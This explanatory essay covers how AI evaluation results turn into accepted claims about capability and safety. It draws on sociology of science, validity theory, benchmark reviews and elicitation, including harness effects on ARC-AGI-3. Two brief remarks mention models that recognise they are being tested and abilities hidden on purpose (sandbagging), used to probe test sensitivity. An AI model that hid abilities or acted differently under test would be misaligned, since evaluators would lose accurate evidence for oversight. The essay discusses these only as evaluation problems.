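# How testing establishes claims about what AI systems can do and how safe they are

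## How a test result becomes an accepted fact

An evaluation is any organised test of an AI system. It can be a set of exam questions that a computer marks in minutes, or an assessment in which outside specialists spend months looking for ways to make a system misbehave. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Developers run evaluations to track their progress and to decide whether a system is ready for release. Customers, regulators and journalists mostly learn the results second-hand.

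An evaluation produces a score or a transcript of what the system did, and people then repeat a claim based on that result. A capability claim is about what a system can do under stated conditions, for example that a model can find the fault in a short program when it has the source files and an hour to work. A safety claim is that a system will not cause some harm, or will cause it rarely enough, under stated conditions. These conditions are part of the claim, but people can easily leave them out when they repeat it.

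Many of the systems that evaluators now test are language models, programs that produce text, including computer code and commands to other software. Developers build them in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses a vast quantity of text to train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The network predicts each fragment of text from the fragments before it, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. In fine-tuning, the developer continues this process on a much smaller collection of examples of the behaviour it wants, such as helpful answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and training adjusts the numbers to favour whatever scored well. The developer can pause at any stage to test the model. *Sociotechnical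 Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) points out that benchmarks are cheap and quick enough for this, and that developers may run them regularly to get a frequent signal of progress. A bad score can lead the developer to add new examples, change the scoring rule or run another round of reinforcement learning, so test results partly shape the model that is released to the public.

The question of how a result from one laboratory or test range becomes an accepted fact is older than AI. Sociologists took it up for laboratory science in the 1970s and extended it to the testing of technology in the late 1980s. Their cases were hormones, missiles and gravitational waves. *Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark, 2020) recounts this history.

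### From the test to the use

People test a machine in one situation because they want to know how it will behave in another. In a 1993 article, the sociologist of technology Trevor Pinch called this step from test to use "projection". It depends on judging that the test and the use are alike in the respects that matter. *The User Paradox in Technology Testing* (Hetland, 2011) quotes Pinch on usability trials, in which a manufacturer watches a few people try out a new device. The manufacturer has to project from the volunteers to future customers, as well as from the test machine to the machine at work, because it cannot be sure that buyers will do what the device requires of them.

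People usually accept without comment that a test is enough like real use, until someone has a reason to deny it. In a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), Pinch, Malcolm Ashmore and Michael Mulkay give an example from Donald MacKenzie's work on ballistic missiles. Test missiles hit their targets on Pacific islands with the required accuracy. American supporters of manned bombers argued that the hits did not show that the missiles would work in a nuclear war, where conditions would be quite different, and more shots at the same islands could not have answered that objection.

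People can use the same argument to discount a failed test. The chapter's example is a scheme in the British health service that gave hospital doctors budgets in the hope that they would use resources more carefully. Iden Wickings, who led the project from 1979, tried the scheme in three districts. He had to abandon the trial in one, progress was slow in the other two, and the measurements gave no firm evidence that doctors had changed their practice. The project's report attributed much of this to an unusual reorganisation of the health service during the trial. On this reasoning, the poor result did not show how the scheme would work under normal conditions.

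Sims (1999), in *Concrete practices*, studied an earthquake-engineering laboratory and disputed that projection is only a matter of people agreeing that two situations are similar. Sims argued that in many cases it is better understood as a set of local practices through which testing changes how people use a technology elsewhere. If that is right, people sometimes create the similarity between test and use by building or operating the technology the way they tested it.

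*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains the problem of projection in AI using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that any set of observations fits several incompatible generalisations. For example, a model might do well on legal questions that each come with the relevant text. One person could describe this success as general legal reasoning, and another as answering legal questions when given the relevant text. Both descriptions fit every question in the set, and a thousand more questions of the same kind would not show which is right. The descriptions lead to different predictions when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law itself, compare the sources and write a memo with citations.

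A claim of any consequence also needs several projections in a row. Reynolds lists four things that a typical argument conflates: the answers of a bare model on a benchmark, the output of a product built on that model, the work after a human has reviewed it, and the consequences once an organisation relies on it. Good evidence for each of two successive steps is not enough to support the two combined, because the first study's conclusion may not match the second study's starting point. For example, one study may test the bare model and the other a product with a search tool, with both described as "the model". Sellers of legal research tools cited how the tools were built when advertising them as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact). When Magesh and colleagues tested such tools in a preregistered evaluation, they measured hallucinations on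 more than 17 per cent of queries.

The judgement of likeness is still not arbitrary. According to Reynolds, people commonly support it by sampling real cases directly, deliberately varying the features that might matter, drawing on background knowledge about which differences are likely to matter, and repeating the test on new systems, sites or periods. Some test makers also state the limits of their tests. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a set of tests of how AI systems affect people, describes its scenarios as controlled stress tests and warns readers not to treat the failure rates as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Even its long conversations cannot represent slow processes such as growing dependency or the loss of a skill. Unlike a missile, a language model may also recognise that it is being tested, which adds another difference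 between test and use.

### How the qualifiers drop away

A careful test report states its conditions. *Laboratory Life* (1979), Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's study of a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, describes how such conditions disappear. Latour and Woolgar placed scientists' statements on a scale of five grades, from speculation up to what everybody in the field takes for granted, and saw the laboratory's work as an effort to move statements along it. As a statement moves up the scale, scientists drop the phrases that tie it to a person, a place and a method. "X's group reports that the substance has this structure" becomes "the substance has this structure", and eventually people rely on the claim without stating it.

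*An Anthropologist Visits the Laboratory*, a chapter of the book, describes how the details of a test drop out of consideration once there is a result. The instructions for one assay, a procedure for measuring a substance, filled six pages and read like a complicated recipe. An assay could occupy two or three people full time for days or weeks, and it depended on antisera from particular goats at particular times of year. The work produced a curve or a sheet of figures, and once the sheet reached the office, the scientists could forget the technicians and the goats and treat the figures as a direct indication of the substance.

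Latour argues in *Science in Action* (1987) that a statement is neither fact nor fiction by itself, and that later users make it one or the other. His example is a sentence that gives the chemical structure of a hormone. One writer uses it as a premise, saying that hospitals can begin trials of a treatment for dwarfism now that Dr Schally has discovered the structure. This draws the reader's attention to the trials. Another writer says that Schally has claimed this structure for several years in his New Orleans laboratory, and that it happens to match the structure of haemoglobin, a frequent contaminant of carelessly purified brain extract. This makes the reader wonder about the purification. Latour calls wording that leads readers away from how a statement was produced a positive modality, and wording that leads them back to it a negative modality.

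A benchmark score can lose its qualifications within a day as people repeat it. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 60 of 100 programming tasks, given ten attempts at each and software for running its own code. A journalist writes that the model solves 60 per cent of programming tasks, and a manager who reads the story tells a colleague that the model can program. Each version follows loosely from the one before, and no single mistake is large enough to notice.

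Latour and Woolgar did not think that a fact with such a history must be false, and for a hormone the loss of detail is often harmless. If the structure is right, it is right in every laboratory, and a doctor doesn't need to know about the experiments with goats. But leaving the conditions out of an AI result changes the claim, because the same model might solve far fewer of the tasks with one attempt instead of ten and no way to run its code. Anyone who wants to check the sentence "the model can program" has to find out how many attempts the model had, what software it could use and how its answers were scored.

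### Weber's detectors and the experimenter's regress

Going back to the laboratory settles a doubt only if researchers can tell whether the experiment worked. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that at the frontier of research they may be unable to tell without already knowing the correct result. His main example was the search for gravitational waves, tiny disturbances of gravity that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts.

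Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built a gravitational-wave detector out of a large aluminium bar. He hung it on a wire in a vacuum, with a stack of lead and rubber disks to keep out ordinary vibration. A passing wave should make the bar vibrate very faintly, and piezoelectric crystals would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. To separate real events from noise, Weber compared the records of two bars in different places. He also compared them with a time delay, to see how many coincidences chance alone would produce. In 1969 he claimed about seven detections a day. That was far too many according to cosmologists' theories, which implied that a universe giving off so much energy would soon burn itself up. Six other experiments then looked for the waves and found nothing. But Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of seminar notes on Collins's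 chapter, records that Weber found fault with all six, and that his critics found fault with five of them.

Collins identified a circular problem here, which he called the experimenter's regress. Finding out whether detectable waves reach the Earth requires a good detector. Checking whether a detector is good requires knowing the correct result, which is a signal if the waves are there and no signal if they are not. But the detector was built to find out whether they are there. Someone who copies a known type of laser avoids this problem because everyone agrees that a working laser emits a beam. With a new phenomenon there is no agreed sign of success, and a failed replication may only mean that the second experimenter was less skilled than the first.

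When Collins interviewed the physicists between 1972 and 1975, they gave him reasons for trusting one experiment over another that had little to do with physics, such as the experimenter's personality, the prestige of the university, experience of running a large laboratory, and even nationality. He concluded that no set of scientific criteria could establish whose findings were valid in this field. Feiten doubts this inference because people may rely on reputation even when better criteria are available. By Collins's account, no single result was decisive, and opinion turned against Weber when one critic, whom Collins calls Q, published an unusually forceful paper. Q's group told him that an ordinary report of a negative result would have "sunk without trace". By 1975, according to an account in Nautilus, physicists agreed that Weber had not substantiated his claim, though Weber himself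 never accepted this.

In *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress* (1999 reprint), Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes on the philosophy of experiment, replied that the physicists had broken the circle by good reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote and which takes his side, sets out the case. Experimenters can calibrate an instrument by checking that it reproduces something they already know. A new spectrometer that shows the familiar lines of hydrogen deserves some trust when used on an unfamiliar substance. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, while Weber could not detect such pulses in his. They also exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. Weber admitted that a programming error had produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and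 he once reported coincidences between records that turned out to be four hours apart.

The sharpest disagreement was over the method of analysis. The critics used a linear algorithm, which was better at picking out the calibration pulses. Weber preferred a nonlinear one, which he thought was better at finding the real waves, and he inferred that the real waves were not short pulses like the calibration pulses. The critics then ran Weber's procedure on their own data, also searched for longer pulses, and still found nothing.

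Collins replies to Franklin that calibration assumes the known signal affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the unknown one. This assumption is usually too obvious to mention, but in the Weber dispute one physicist challenged it, arguing that an electrostatic pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a gravitational wave acting on the whole bar. (Collins describes the pulses as electrostatic, the encyclopedia as acoustic.) On a web page about the book, Collins maintains that Weber could have held out longer if he had refused to accept the pulses as a fair substitute. He adds that Franklin misreads him, since he never said that the critics behaved irrationally or that replication is impossible. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) summarizes Franklin as holding that calibration can validate a result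 independently of how physicists interpret it, and Collins as holding that only an agreement from outside the experimental procedure ends the regress.

Franklin has the stronger case about Weber, because the programming error and the four-hour gap count against Weber whatever one thinks of the pulses. But Collins's point about calibration still holds. Calibration uses a known signal to stand in for an unknown one, much as Pinch describes a test standing in for use. This matters most when nobody has an undisputed example of what they are looking for. To check whether a test would reveal an ability that a model is hiding, for instance, an evaluator can train a model to hide one and see whether the test finds it. The evaluator must then assume that an ability hidden on purpose resembles one that ordinary training has left hidden. Developers also routinely adjust models between tests, a complication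 that Weber's critics did not face with the waves.

### Two senses of independence

The usual remedy for doubts of this kind is an independent check, which can mean two things. One is independence of the result, meaning that other people get the same answer with other equipment. The *Experiment in Physics* entry borrows an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who noted that the same pattern of dots in a cell appears under ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes. These instruments work on different physical principles and go wrong in different ways, so they are very unlikely to all produce the same false pattern.

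The other is the evaluator's independence. The evaluator should not rely on the developer for money, access or goodwill, or have a stake in the outcome. The health service trial had an evaluation group of senior managers, professors and clinicians, which was presented publicly as impartial. One member privately told Pinch and his colleagues that the group "got too close" to Wickings and drifted into helping the project to work, when it should have judged the project as it stood. The same member believed that the government had already decided to press ahead and was hurrying the group to report. The health department had also made the group responsible for publicising the scheme if the group approved of it.

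Either kind of independence can exist without the other. A developer's own engineers may get a score that any competitor could reproduce. An outside body with no stake in the result may repeat the developer's mistakes if it uses the developer's test software and version of the model.

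## Stating the claim and matching it to the test

Two laboratories can confirm or contradict each other only if they test the same claim, and people often state claims about AI too loosely for that. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out a series of steps) could "reliably complete some tasks" that would take a human programmer about half an hour. Newer agents can do much longer tasks, but the sentence still shows what a claim can leave out. It specifies the length of the tasks, but not which agents could do them, what tools they had, what kind of programming was involved, or whether "reliably" means half the time or 99 times in 100.

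### Writing a claim that a test can support

A checkable version, with invented figures, might read: "The March release of agent A, with a code editor, permission to run programs and one attempt per task, fixes about 80 per cent of faults in Python programs that take an experienced programmer half an hour to fix." The release matters because developers often update a model without changing its name. The tools and the number of attempts are also part of the claim. The range of tasks and the success rate let a reader work out which results would count against the claim. A safety claim needs the same parts, with a rate of harm instead of a success rate, plus an account of how hard the testers tried to cause the harm.

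Even a success rate can be ambiguous, because a figure of 80 per cent may describe either the questions in the benchmark or the much larger pool of similar questions that its makers could have used. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, call the rate for the larger pool "generalized accuracy" and treat it as a separate quantity. They estimated it for 22 models on three popular benchmarks.

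How much evidence a claim needs also depends on its verb. For "it can", one success may be enough if nobody helped, the model had no access to the answer, and luck is an unlikely explanation. Luck is a serious concern with a four-option question but hardly any with a long working program. "It usually does" needs a sample of tasks and attempts, and the sample's size limits how precisely the rate can be estimated. "It cannot" needs a search that would have found the ability if the model had it, because a capable model may fail when the prompt is poor or a tool is missing.

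The claim that a model can do a task may be true even when the claim that it usually does is false. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues ran repeated trials and found that the highest scores came from answers the models were unlikely to produce. The models could do the tasks, but they would probably fail on any one attempt.

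### What makes a score evidence

An evaluator can watch a model fix a bug but cannot directly observe properties such as reasoning or harmlessness, which psychologists call constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for the property it is said to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea for psychological tests in 1955. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes their remark that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". The same score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

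Bean and colleagues group several narrower questions under construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues list it as one of five kinds of validity, along with content, criterion, external and consequential validity. The things to check are much the same under either scheme.

Content validity is whether a test covers the range of cases that the claim is about. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not show that a model can handle large numbers. A test can also require things that have nothing to do with the claim. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required answers in a strict data format, so a model that knows the answer may lose the mark over a misplaced bracket. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a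 similar fault in coding benchmarks. Programmers wrote many of the tests to check one particular change to the code, and these tests can reject other changes that would also solve the problem.

Criterion validity concerns agreement with a standard that people already trust, such as expert judgement or a later outcome. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked this for SWE-bench Verified in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The benchmark has 500 problems from open-source software projects, and a program marks each solution by running tests on the changed code. METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five models, the newest from 2025, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each change. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted,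 and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore treated 68 per cent as equivalent to a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their benchmark score, and roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests would not have been accepted into the project.

Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, while others did not solve the problem or broke code elsewhere. METR did not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR also thought better prompting would probably remove many of the faults.

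A result has external validity if it holds in other settings, or when details that shouldn't matter are changed. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (2025). Other researchers had found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. One kind of puzzle asks how pqrs should change if abc changes to abd. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models versions of these puzzles with a reordered alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse.

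A model may also reach the right answer in a way the test's makers did not intend. Mitchell's group gave three reasoning models puzzles that involve working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and asked for both the rule and the finished grid. When the models got the grid right, they gave the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, against about 90 per cent for people. A stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a model worked, but the gap suggests that accuracy alone overstated the models' grasp of the concepts. Psychologists look for such problems by comparing tests. Scores on a test should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and should not simply follow scores on tests of something else, such as memory for facts (discriminant validity).

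Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on a score. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and developers of those models have extra duties. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), warns that regulators could trust unsafe systems or restrict safe ones if the benchmarks do not measure what matters for safety. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) reports some theorists' objection that including consequences in the definition of validity makes it so broad that it is hard to say where anyone establishes it. It helps to consider accuracy and consequences separately, since a test may measure an ability accurately and still do harm when an official misuses the score.

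### Where a science quiz stops supporting a claim about reasoning

The Stanford brief gives three questions for matching a claim to its test: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match?

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen and colleagues give a fuller procedure. They first ask whether the claim is about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, or about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook. They then ask whether the evaluator measured the thing the claim is about. If not, they ask whether the measurement predicts that thing directly or only through a construct that is supposed to underlie both.

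The evidence needed depends on the claim. Every claim needs content and external validity. Suppose a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and someone claims that it will also do well on questions from a mathematics textbook. That claim mainly needs criterion validity, which an evaluator could show by giving both sets of questions to many models and checking that the Olympiad scores predict the textbook scores. If the claim is that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, no such direct check is available. The evaluator has to show that Olympiad problems draw on all the main parts of mathematical reasoning, and that models do not solve them mainly by some other means.

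The brief applies this to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65 per cent of them correctly. Some developers have presented high scores as a sign of graduate-level reasoning.

The narrowest claim is that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. Salaudeen and colleagues find that GPQA mostly supports this claim, because experts chose the questions and the test's format matches the claim. The brief says GPQA generalises to other graduate-level assessments, but the paper behind it describes this as unverified because there was no comparison with other multiple-choice science tests.

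A broader claim is that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. The evidence does not cover this claim, which is no longer limited to multiple-choice questions or to the three sciences. To support it, Salaudeen and colleagues would want questions from fields such as medicine and engineering, some of them open-ended, and a comparison with real graduate exams.

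The claim that the model has a general ability to reason is largely unsupported. A model might do well on GPQA because it knows a great deal of science or has memorised similar questions. To support the claim, evaluators would need to test different kinds of reasoning and show that GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning and that success carries over to problems outside science, such as logic puzzles. A claim that a high GPQA score means a model is good at medical diagnosis would need further evidence that scientific reasoning carries over to medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning leads to correct diagnoses.

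How much of this work is worth doing depends on what could go wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues would ask for strict conditions and independent replication before anyone relied on a claim about reasoning in medical triage, but much less if the model only had to solve puzzles in a game.

### How benchmark papers define and support their claims

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers do this work. They began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" (large language model) or "language model". A small OpenAI model narrowed these to 522, and the team checked its judgement against human decisions on a sample of 50. Twenty-nine specialists then reviewed the 522 by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially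 changed an old one.

For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, what task it used, how it scored answers and what its authors claimed. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve word problems from school mathematics, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the correct one.

About 22 per cent of the papers did not define what they were measuring. Nearly half of those that did (47.8 per cent) used a contested definition, as often happens with a target like harmlessness. According to the results section, 42.6 per cent of the papers reused data from existing benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the 38.2 per cent given in the recommendations for reuse of earlier benchmarks or human exams. Only 16 per cent compared results using statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, which help readers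 judge whether a difference between two models is real. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and just over half of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the shortage of statistics is far too large for their disagreement to explain. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

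Even with a clear definition, people can stretch a result later. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics but ask for more clarity when people move from claims about "math problems" to claims about "logical reasoning". Official guidance offers limited help with that step. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, open for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, published a guide to automated evaluations that excludes the interpretation of results.

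### Scores and theories of capability

An average score looks like a plain measurement. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that it is already an inference, because anyone who treats it as a sign of capability has assumed something about how capability produces answers. The usual assumption is what psychologists call classical test theory. It treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε:

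φ = θ + ε

The errors average to zero and are unrelated to ability. In practice, this means taking the mean over all the questions, so each counts equally.

Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams, makes a different assumption. Each question *i* has a difficulty *b* and a number *a* for how strongly success depends on ability. In the simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is

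P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ − b))

If *a* is 1, a model with ability 1 has a 73 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 per cent chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. A model that gets 73 per cent on the harder questions must have an ability of 3. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy but different abilities if their questions differ in difficulty.

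Other theories split ability into separate skills and specify which skills each question needs. They also allow for slips, where a model has the skills but answers incorrectly, and for lucky guesses, where it lacks them but answers correctly.

Jo and Wilson tried four such theories on seven open models, using eight tasks with several phrasings of the prompts. Averaging and item response theory ranked the models in mostly the same order. However, one model was equally accurate on tasks about word categories and sarcasm detection, but item response theory estimated its ability to be lower on the sarcasm task because those questions were easier. Estimates of separate skills depended more on the choice of theory. One version could explain poor film recommendations only by weak social reasoning. When Jo and Wilson included world knowledge as another skill, it accounted for much of the failure,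 and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly even though the models' answers were the same.

The experiment was small, and Jo and Wilson drew up the lists of skills themselves, but it is enough for their argument, which requires only that reasonable evaluators could choose differently and get different results. They also point out that these theories treat errors as random, while language models make systematic errors that depend on phrasing and context. They propose that evaluators publish a card with each result, explaining what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which conditions the evaluator held fixed or averaged over, and whether the conclusion holds under another theory.

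Researchers disagree about where a theory of capability should come from. Freiesleben compares three accounts from psychology. In Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the ability really exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, since researchers have traced only fairly narrow behaviours to particular parts of a neural network. In the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, researchers judge whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score, but the account gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account, which defines an ability by its relations to other abilities and to observable tasks. In a well-supported theory of human abilities, for example, reasoning is linked to working memory and processing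 speed, and people who score highly on one tend to score highly on the others. Freiesleben recommends starting from that theory before building any benchmark, while accepting that these relations may differ in language models.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, thinks it is misguided to import a whole theory of human abilities, and started instead from the models' test scores. Kearns applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores on different tasks rise and fall together, to the results of 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles. The standard version of the method found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variation. Earlier researchers had interpreted a factor like this as general ability. Kearns argues that it is mostly a stand-in for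 model size, since size alone accounted for almost half of the variation in the factor.

Kearns then built a model in which size influences several abilities, and an S-shaped curve relates ability to score. Three factors replaced the single dominant one, explaining 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. However, a version with the curve but without the size term produced almost the same three factors, which weakens the result as evidence against general ability. Kearns's model also predicted scores on a task that was not used to fit it with a smaller average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. All the puzzles were multiple-choice, many were artificial, and none concerned safety.

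### What a narrow benchmark can still do

Many people who use benchmarks don't need a settled definition of the ability being tested. Salaudeen and colleagues take up an argument by the psychologists Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen that a test is valid for a purpose if it serves that purpose well. If Olympiad scores reliably predict accuracy in college linear algebra, a college can use them to make that prediction, even if theorists disagree about whether the test measures reasoning or pattern recognition. Computer vision offers some support for this view. Training methods that raised scores on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, also tended to produce better models for other tasks.

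Jo and Wilson accept that engineers may use simple averages as a quick guide when improving a system. They worry about other people reusing the scores, for instance as evidence of scientific progress, without knowing the assumptions behind them.

METR likewise says that its findings are no reason to stop comparing models by benchmark, and advises forecasters to treat the scores as one piece of evidence among several. Its study also shows why scores should be checked against the outcome that matters. The models improved about 10 percentage points a year more slowly when judged by reviewers than when scored by the benchmark, although that estimate was uncertain and shrank when METR counted only the leading model at each date. GPT-5 was also substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study, a difference that automatic tests of whether code works could easily miss.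 A company choosing among coding models could use the benchmark to draw up a shortlist and then ask its own programmers to review a sample of each model's work.

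## Finding out what the system can do, and reading its failures

A test shows what a system did with one set of prompts, tools and attempts. Luck and shortcuts aside, the system can do at least that well, and a better set-up might show that it can do more. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability. If p(s) is the success rate with set-up s, and B is the most that anyone will spend, then

ability at cost B = the largest p(s) among all set-ups that cost no more than B

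An evaluator who tries five set-ups finds the best of those five. The statement "it cannot" is about all the others as well.

A model can be much more capable than its test scores suggest. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 had been in public use for several months before people discovered that it did better on hard problems if they asked it to write out its reasoning. Adding "think step by step" to a prompt can be enough for a model to do well on whole categories of mathematics problems that it would otherwise fail. Earlier tests of GPT-3 had underestimated its ability on such problems, and no one could tell this from the scores.

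### Raising the lower bound

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a system can give. It usually begins with the prompt, because rewording a request takes only some time and a few more runs. A better prompt shows whether the model had misread the task or the form of answer required. But *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a guide for political and social scientists, warns that tricks that help one model often fail with another, and that nobody can recognise a good prompt just by reading it. Results also depend on who is asking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different restrictions, reports that testers with more scientific expertise got more out of the model on chemistry tasks.

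The next step is to improve the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Improving it takes engineering work, but shows whether the model failed because it lacked something a real user would have, such as a way to run code or a record of what it had already tried.

The evaluator can then pay for more attempts. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

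1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. It will fail all 20 the other 36 per cent of the time, so 20 failures are weak evidence that it can't do the task. More attempts cost more, and a user benefits from them only if something, such as a program that tests code, can pick out the right answer. Many models also have a setting for how much reasoning they write before answering, and more reasoning usually makes each answer more expensive.

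Fine-tuning comes last. Argyle and colleagues call it the most resource-intensive option and note that it can damage a model's other abilities. The evaluator needs correct examples, and either the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or a training service from the developer. Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that no prompt has reached, but it can also teach a new one, so a model that succeeds after training on thousands of examples may not have had the ability before. If anyone can download the weights, what the model can do after fine-tuning may still be what matters, because users can train it too.

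### Harness effects on ARC-AGI-3

The organisation ARC Prize launched the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted moves, and has to discover what the moves do and how to win. The score compares the number of moves the player makes with a human baseline, and 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

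In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff read the model's attempts and found that ARC Prize's harness discarded its private reasoning after every move. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest entries. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

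In the same month, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, described a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. With this harness and no change to its weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games. Some of the gain may have come from repetition, because any game scoring below 80 got a second run with more reasoning, and the higher score counted. Anyone can also study the public games when designing a harness, so the result is weaker evidence about performance on new games. Still, the same model had scored 13, 38 and 95 per cent on the same games.

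The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply to OpenAI, which was that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from two harnesses. The adapted one preserves a model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for OpenAI's next model on the semi-private games, with costs rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

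| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

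An evaluator who kept the standard harness and only raised the reasoning effort would have got a score no higher than 63 per cent. Changing the harness raised the score to 97 per cent, even at the lowest effort setting, and cost less.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent with the adapted harness in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. On the standard harness it scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The harness can also change which model scores higher. Another November post by Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79 per cent on the standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's *Results*, however, Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 per cent, behind GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 per cent.

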